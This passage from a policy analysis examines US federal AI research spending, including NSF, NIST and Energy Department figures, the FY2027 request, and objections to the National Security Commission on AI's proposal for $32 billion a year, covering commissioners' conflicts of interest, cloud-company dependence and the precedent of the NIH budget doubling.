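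Counts of NSF's AI spending also differ. The administration requested $655 million for AI at NSF in FY2026, a 3 percent increase over FY2024, but the NITRD tables list the request as $517 million, a 37 percent cut from their own FY2024 figure. The two counts evidently define AI differently, so Congress's instruction to keep NSF's AI spending at its FY2024 level could mean quite different amounts.

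### Safety, testing and standards

There is no official figure for spending on AI safety research. The council's 2026 supplement lists six focus areas for AI research. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, including work on understanding and controlling them, and another is standards, benchmarks and evaluation. But its tables break down spending only by agency and by broad field of computing.

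NIST's budget is the nearest substitute. Its AI research came to about $56 million in FY2025, which was 1.7 percent of the non-defense total and roughly double the $28 million it had after Congress acted on the FY2020 budget. The Biden administration had requested $95 million for FY2025, close to the $93 million Congress had authorized.

Other agencies also fund safety work. In its FY2025 budget request, the Biden administration sought $30 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration to start building computing facilities for red-teaming, which means testing AI systems by trying to make them fail or do harm. It also requested $16 million more for a group of Homeland Security projects that included AI security, and an increase for research on trustworthy AI at the Energy Department. The later tables don't show how much of this money the agencies received. NIST's 1.7 percent is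 therefore too low as an estimate of the government's safety research, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### What the count may miss

The largest doubtful item is the Energy Department's supercomputers. In FY2025, the department had $772 million for high-capability computing facilities and the software that runs on them, but counted only $60 million as AI. Scientists also use these machines for climate models, physics simulations and other work, so the low share may have been fair when the department first set it. That share is harder to defend now that the machines increasingly train and run AI models. Counting all $772 million as AI would raise the FY2025 total to about $4 billion, a quarter of the commission's figure for that year.

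NITRD's non-defense agencies spent about $8.1 billion in FY2025 on computing research of every kind, including wireless networks, cybersecurity and education. Even if all of that had been for AI, the total in NITRD's accounts would have been only about half of $16 billion.

Some money lies outside those accounts. The intelligence agencies' research arm takes part in NITRD but has no line in the tables. Donated computing, such as the companies' contributions to the NAIRR pilot, isn't federal spending.

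The $2.2 billion for FY2026 can't include a budget for the Genesis Mission, because the request was six months old when President Trump launched the mission in November 2025. The mission is meant to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a shared research platform. Some of its work will probably show up in later counts as Energy Department AI research, but work that uses existing laboratories and machines may stay under other headings, which would make the government's effort look smaller than it is.

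### The FY2027 request

The administration's FY2027 budget, published in April 2026, would move money further toward computing and away from university research. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Energy Department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. It also proposed cutting NIH by $5 billion, NIST by $993 million, and NSF by 55 percent, to $4 billion. The budget would cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion but protect its AI work.

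The agencies facing the cuts funded about two-thirds of non-defense AI research in FY2025, so the $1.2 billion for supercomputers might not make up for what the other programs would lose. If the Energy Department classified that money as it did its computing facilities in FY2025, less than $100 million of it would appear in the official count of AI research. Congress rejected nearly identical cuts for FY2026, though, so the request is a poor guide to the final budget.

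## Do the main objections hold?

Congress never provided the $32 billion, so nobody can directly check what the money would have done. The evidence on the objections comes from the commission's own proposals, the few smaller programs that went ahead, and an earlier surge in medical research funding.

### The commissioners stood to gain

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sell AI or the computing it runs on. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Schmidt cut his last formal ties with Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2020, but *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) put his remaining stake at about $5.3 billion. At a conference the commission hosted in 2019, while he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Schmidt introduced a Pentagon general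 and a Google executive as friends he worked "with, and for". As the audience laughed, he said he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest.

Schmidt also had money in AI start-ups. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, lists Abacus.AI and Rebellion Defense, a contractor that makes AI for the military. According to MIT Sloan, Schmidt drew attention in 2022 for not publicly disclosing his investments in several AI start-ups while he was chair. He had filed a 38-page ethics form, but the government withheld all of it from the public. Some items on critics' lists are weaker evidence. For example, Winters includes Sandbox AQ, an Alphabet spin-off, but Schmidt became its chairman in 2022, after the commission had dissolved.

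The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that in 2019 a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. The commission's 2021 final report cited Hillhouse as an example of the challenge the West faced. Emails also show a commission employee agreeing to help plan Schmidt's AI meetings on a personal trip to China, which may have broken federal ethics rules. These findings are awkward for Schmidt, but they don't fit the theory that he talked up the Chinese threat to enrich himself, because a successful American effort to stay ahead would, if anything, have hurt the Hillhouse investment.

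Winters works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that sued the commission in September 2019. The commission had by then worked for months without opening any of its meetings to the public. A federal judge ruled that December that it had to release records. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to hold its meetings in public, Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported. The commissioners first requested a doubling in March 2020, before the June ruling, but approved the $32 billion at an open meeting.

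Schmidt's spokesperson told Northrop that executives like him "volunteer their time and follow all conflict of interest rules". Moore and Horvitz went further and abstained from Chapters 2 and 11, VentureBeat reported. Chapter 11 contains the $32 billion recommendation, but that may not be why they abstained. Horvitz said he had stayed out of recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). NSCAI also made recommendations of that kind in its blueprint for Chapter 11, where it advised agencies to buy more commercial AI and the Pentagon to aim for four times as many contracts with young technology companies.

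VentureBeat did not report that Jassy, Catz or Schmidt abstained. Jassy's company sold cloud computing to the government, and Schmidt had backed a young defense contractor.

The conflict of interest was real, and the abstentions addressed only part of it. The evidence that it led to the $32 billion figure is much weaker. Companies could expect to gain more from the purchasing advice than from research money that would pass through science agencies, and Northrop found no sign that Schmidt's companies received special treatment. Even so, the commissioners chose the figure by judgment instead of costing a program. Congress was being asked to trust that judgment, and it could have weighed the advice better if Schmidt's investments had been public.

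After the commission closed, Schmidt continued to campaign for the $32 billion through its successor, SCSP. He cofounded SCSP in 2021 and remains its chair and main funder, according to Fortune (2025). About a dozen of the commission's staff moved there, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, and Work joined its board of advisers. SCSP now hosts an AI exposition in Washington, where Mississippi's governor told Fortune in 2025 that he had come to meet the people who decide where to invest. EPIC could force the commission to open its files because the commission was a federal agency, but SCSP is a private nonprofit and has no such duty.

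### The money would go to the big cloud companies

In October 2021 two research groups, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), asked the government to reconsider NAIRR, the planned computing resource for academics. They argued that the government could realistically supply so much computing in the short or medium term only by licensing it from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and similar companies. Paying these companies would strengthen their control over AI research, which the program was meant to reduce. Researchers would depend on them for software tools as well as hardware. The two groups wanted the money spent on scholarships, on research into AI's social effects, and on ways for affected communities to influence how AI is used.

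The critics had good grounds for suspicion. The commission wanted NAIRR to use partnerships with industry and avoid the startup cost of a government data center. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had led the campaign for a national research cloud. John Etchemendy, one of its directors, had told *Science* that building a public supercomputer center would be a "huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete.

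Daniel Ho and three coauthors, also at Stanford, took a different view of public computing in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They proposed buying commercial cloud credits at first while the government built its own machines. They noted that many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as running their own systems. Their main reply to the critics was that power over AI research was already concentrated in a few companies and doing nothing would concentrate it further. New PhDs in AI had once been as likely to enter academia as industry, but were now twice as likely to choose industry.

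That reply makes a persuasive case for public computing, but the cost figures also support the critics. If cloud credits cost several times as much as public machines, the "short term" phase would be a good deal for the cloud companies, and temporary arrangements like this tend to last.

NAIRR has not been much of a subsidy so far. Companies donated part of the pilot's computing, two university supercomputer centers won the contract to run its operations, and NSF is building a large public machine in Texas. The two groups were wrong that licensing was the only plausible route. They were closer to right about dependence, since the companies chose what to give.

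NAIRR's proposed $30 million a year was also only about a tenth of one percent of the $32 billion. The commission did not limit how much of the remaining money grant recipients could spend on commercial computing, and at that scale many would have rented it. The objection is therefore stronger against the full $32 billion than against NAIRR, the program the critics were writing about.

### Industry already pays for AI

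Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, about 33 times federal non-defense AI research spending in FY2025. Even the full $32 billion a year would have been less than a third of the private figure. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in research spending, because investment in AI companies also pays for products, sales and buildings. But it's reasonable to ask what public money adds when companies are spending so much of their own.

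CSIS answers that public and private research complement each other. Government money tends to pay for early ideas, and companies turn them into products. CSIS agrees with the commission that companies underinvest in basic research, and thinks this is true even when their total budgets are enormous. CSIS names interpretability (working out how AI systems reach their outputs), cybersecurity and privacy as fields with large public benefits but limited short-term returns for any one company.

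History supports the complement argument, since federal agencies paid for early work on neural networks, computer vision and language processing long before these made anyone much money. However, CSIS gives examples but doesn't estimate how much research would go undone today without federal funding. Leading AI companies now study interpretability and security themselves, partly because they need systems that customers can trust. The argument supports some public research, especially where companies have little reason to publish or share what they learn. It gives no reason to prefer $32 billion to $10 billion, and CSIS concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible.

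Another test is the commission's warning that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Schmidt was more cautious at the meeting that approved the final report, saying that "we are ahead but that they are catching up", according to Defense One. More than half of that decade has passed, and the federal money never came.

American companies still release the most capable models, but their lead has narrowed, as the Atlantic Council noted in June 2026. The United States evidently did not need $32 billion a year in federal research money to keep that lead.

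This outcome counts against the more alarming versions of the commission's argument. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher, told Northrop in 2022 that he saw an "enduring lead" for the United States, and so far he has been right about who is ahead. But the lead is shrinking, and Schmidt's 2021 description also fits the record fairly well.

The continued American lead is weak evidence about whether the research money would have been worth spending. Private investment may have made up for its absence, and American limits on chip exports may have slowed Chinese companies. Benchmark scores don't measure how well either country's military uses AI, or how many students its universities train. Basic research is also slow to produce results. According to the commission, machine learning took about two decades to go from an academic interest to a commercial one, so a spending increase that began in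 FY2022 might have done little for the models of 2026.

### Doubling every year is too fast

Congress has rapidly increased research funding before. It doubled NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or about 15 percent a year, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. The commission wanted AI research funding to double every year. The final increase, from $16 billion to $32 billion, would have added $16 billion in one year, compared with the $13.5 billion NIH gained over five years.

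Universities responded to the doubling of the NIH budget by expanding and hiring. By the time the doubling ended, they had created far more demand for grants than the budget could meet, as *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* describes. A researcher's chance of winning NIH funding fell by a third between 2003 and 2006, according to *The Impact of National Institutes of Health Funding on U.S. Cardiovascular Disease*. Success rates later reached historic lows. The 2008 recession and the automatic budget cuts of 2013 worsened the decline, but they can't explain why it began in 2003.

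Much of the harm fell on young scientists. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* links the boom to a rapid increase in postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary posts after their PhDs. Many had trained abroad, since American universities could not produce new PhDs quickly enough. Permanent faculty jobs did not increase to match. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of PhD faculty at medical schools grew by 48 percent between 1993 and 2004, then leveled off. The two findings are probably compatible, because the second count starts five years before the doubling and includes PhD faculty without permanent posts.

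Much of the damage came from the sudden end to the growth. By 2013 NIH's budget was only $2.1 billion above its 2003 level, and inflation had cut its purchasing power by 21.7 percent, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*. Congress then added $2 billion to $3 billion a year from FY2016 to FY2020, raising the budget by more than a third. A defender of the commission could reasonably conclude that fast growth is fine as long as Congress sustains the funding and avoids sudden freezes.

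AI also differs from medicine in ways that help the commission's case. The commission's schedule started from a much smaller base, and NSF already had more good AI proposals than it could fund. Graduates who couldn't find academic posts would have had plenty of companies to join. AI research also needs a lot of computing, which the government can buy faster than universities can train professors.

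These differences make the first steps look manageable. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion, and perhaps to $8 billion, would have meant funding more of the proposals NSF was turning away, building shared computers and paying more students. The later steps are much harder to defend. Experienced researchers were scarce and companies were already hiring them away, so much of any sudden increase might have gone to higher salaries. The commission's schedule also ended in its highest-funded year, with no plan for FY2027.

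Advance notice would have helped a little. The NIH doubling surprised most biomedical scientists, whereas the commission published its figures for each year. But Congress had often appropriated less for NSF than it authorized, so universities could not have relied on those figures, and hiring in the expectation of $32 billion in FY2026 would have been a serious risk. This objection has the best evidence of the five, though it applies to the pace of the increase and not to the case for spending more.

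### Racing China came before safety and rights

The commissioners mentioned China more than 600 times in their final report, by Northrop's count. Critics thought this focus on China made safeguards look like a handicap. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that talk of a "tech cold war" helped large companies portray regulation as a threat to the national interest. Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, told Northrop it made no sense to condemn what China was doing with AI and also claim to be in a race with it, since people in a race are running toward the same thing.

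These critics can point to Schmidt's own remarks. In December 2021, according to the Tech Transparency Project, he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI. He later opposed a proposed six-month pause on new AI models because he thought it would benefit China. He made both remarks after the commission had closed, so they are better evidence of the chair's views than of the commission's recommendations.

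Those recommendations included several safeguards. EPIC, one of the commission's harshest critics, lists mandatory risk assessments for federal AI, an independent auditor, stronger powers for the government's privacy oversight board, and a task force to propose legal limits. Winters, also writing for EPIC, accused the commission of "lip service" and of making no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. That accusation is hard to accept given the safeguards EPIC itself lists.

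A fairer complaint is that the commission put off binding rules. EPIC had asked it to propose firm limits on the use of AI, but it instead proposed a task force to consider them. It also declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to ignore one. It did, however, want an international agreement never to automate the use of nuclear weapons. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the government should establish civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed AI systems widely. Civil-society groups raised similar concerns in a "shadow report" responding to the 2024 Senate roadmap, which had revived the $32 billion proposal.

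Bajraktari replied that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use, and that the competition with China was ultimately about values. The commissioners also made a practical argument for safety in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, warning that if AI systems were unreliable or caused serious harm, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. On this view, testing helps the country compete, because a military or hospital can't make much use of a system it doesn't trust.

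This argument works well for reliability, where the user and the public mostly want the same thing, but less well for rights. A surveillance system can be accurate, thoroughly tested and popular with the agency that runs it, and still violate people's privacy. Research on privacy techniques would help only if the law or the agency's leaders required their use.

The report's budget supports the critics more than its text does. The commission reserved none of the $32 billion for testing, robustness or privacy. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies had already warned about this kind of imbalance in May 2019, finding "little indication" that investment in AI oversight was a high priority, according to EPIC. The commissioners could have reserved a fixed share of each year's total for safety and privacy research without weakening their argument about China. Even 5 percent would have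 come to $1.6 billion in FY2026, nearly 30 times what NIST spent on all its AI research in FY2025.
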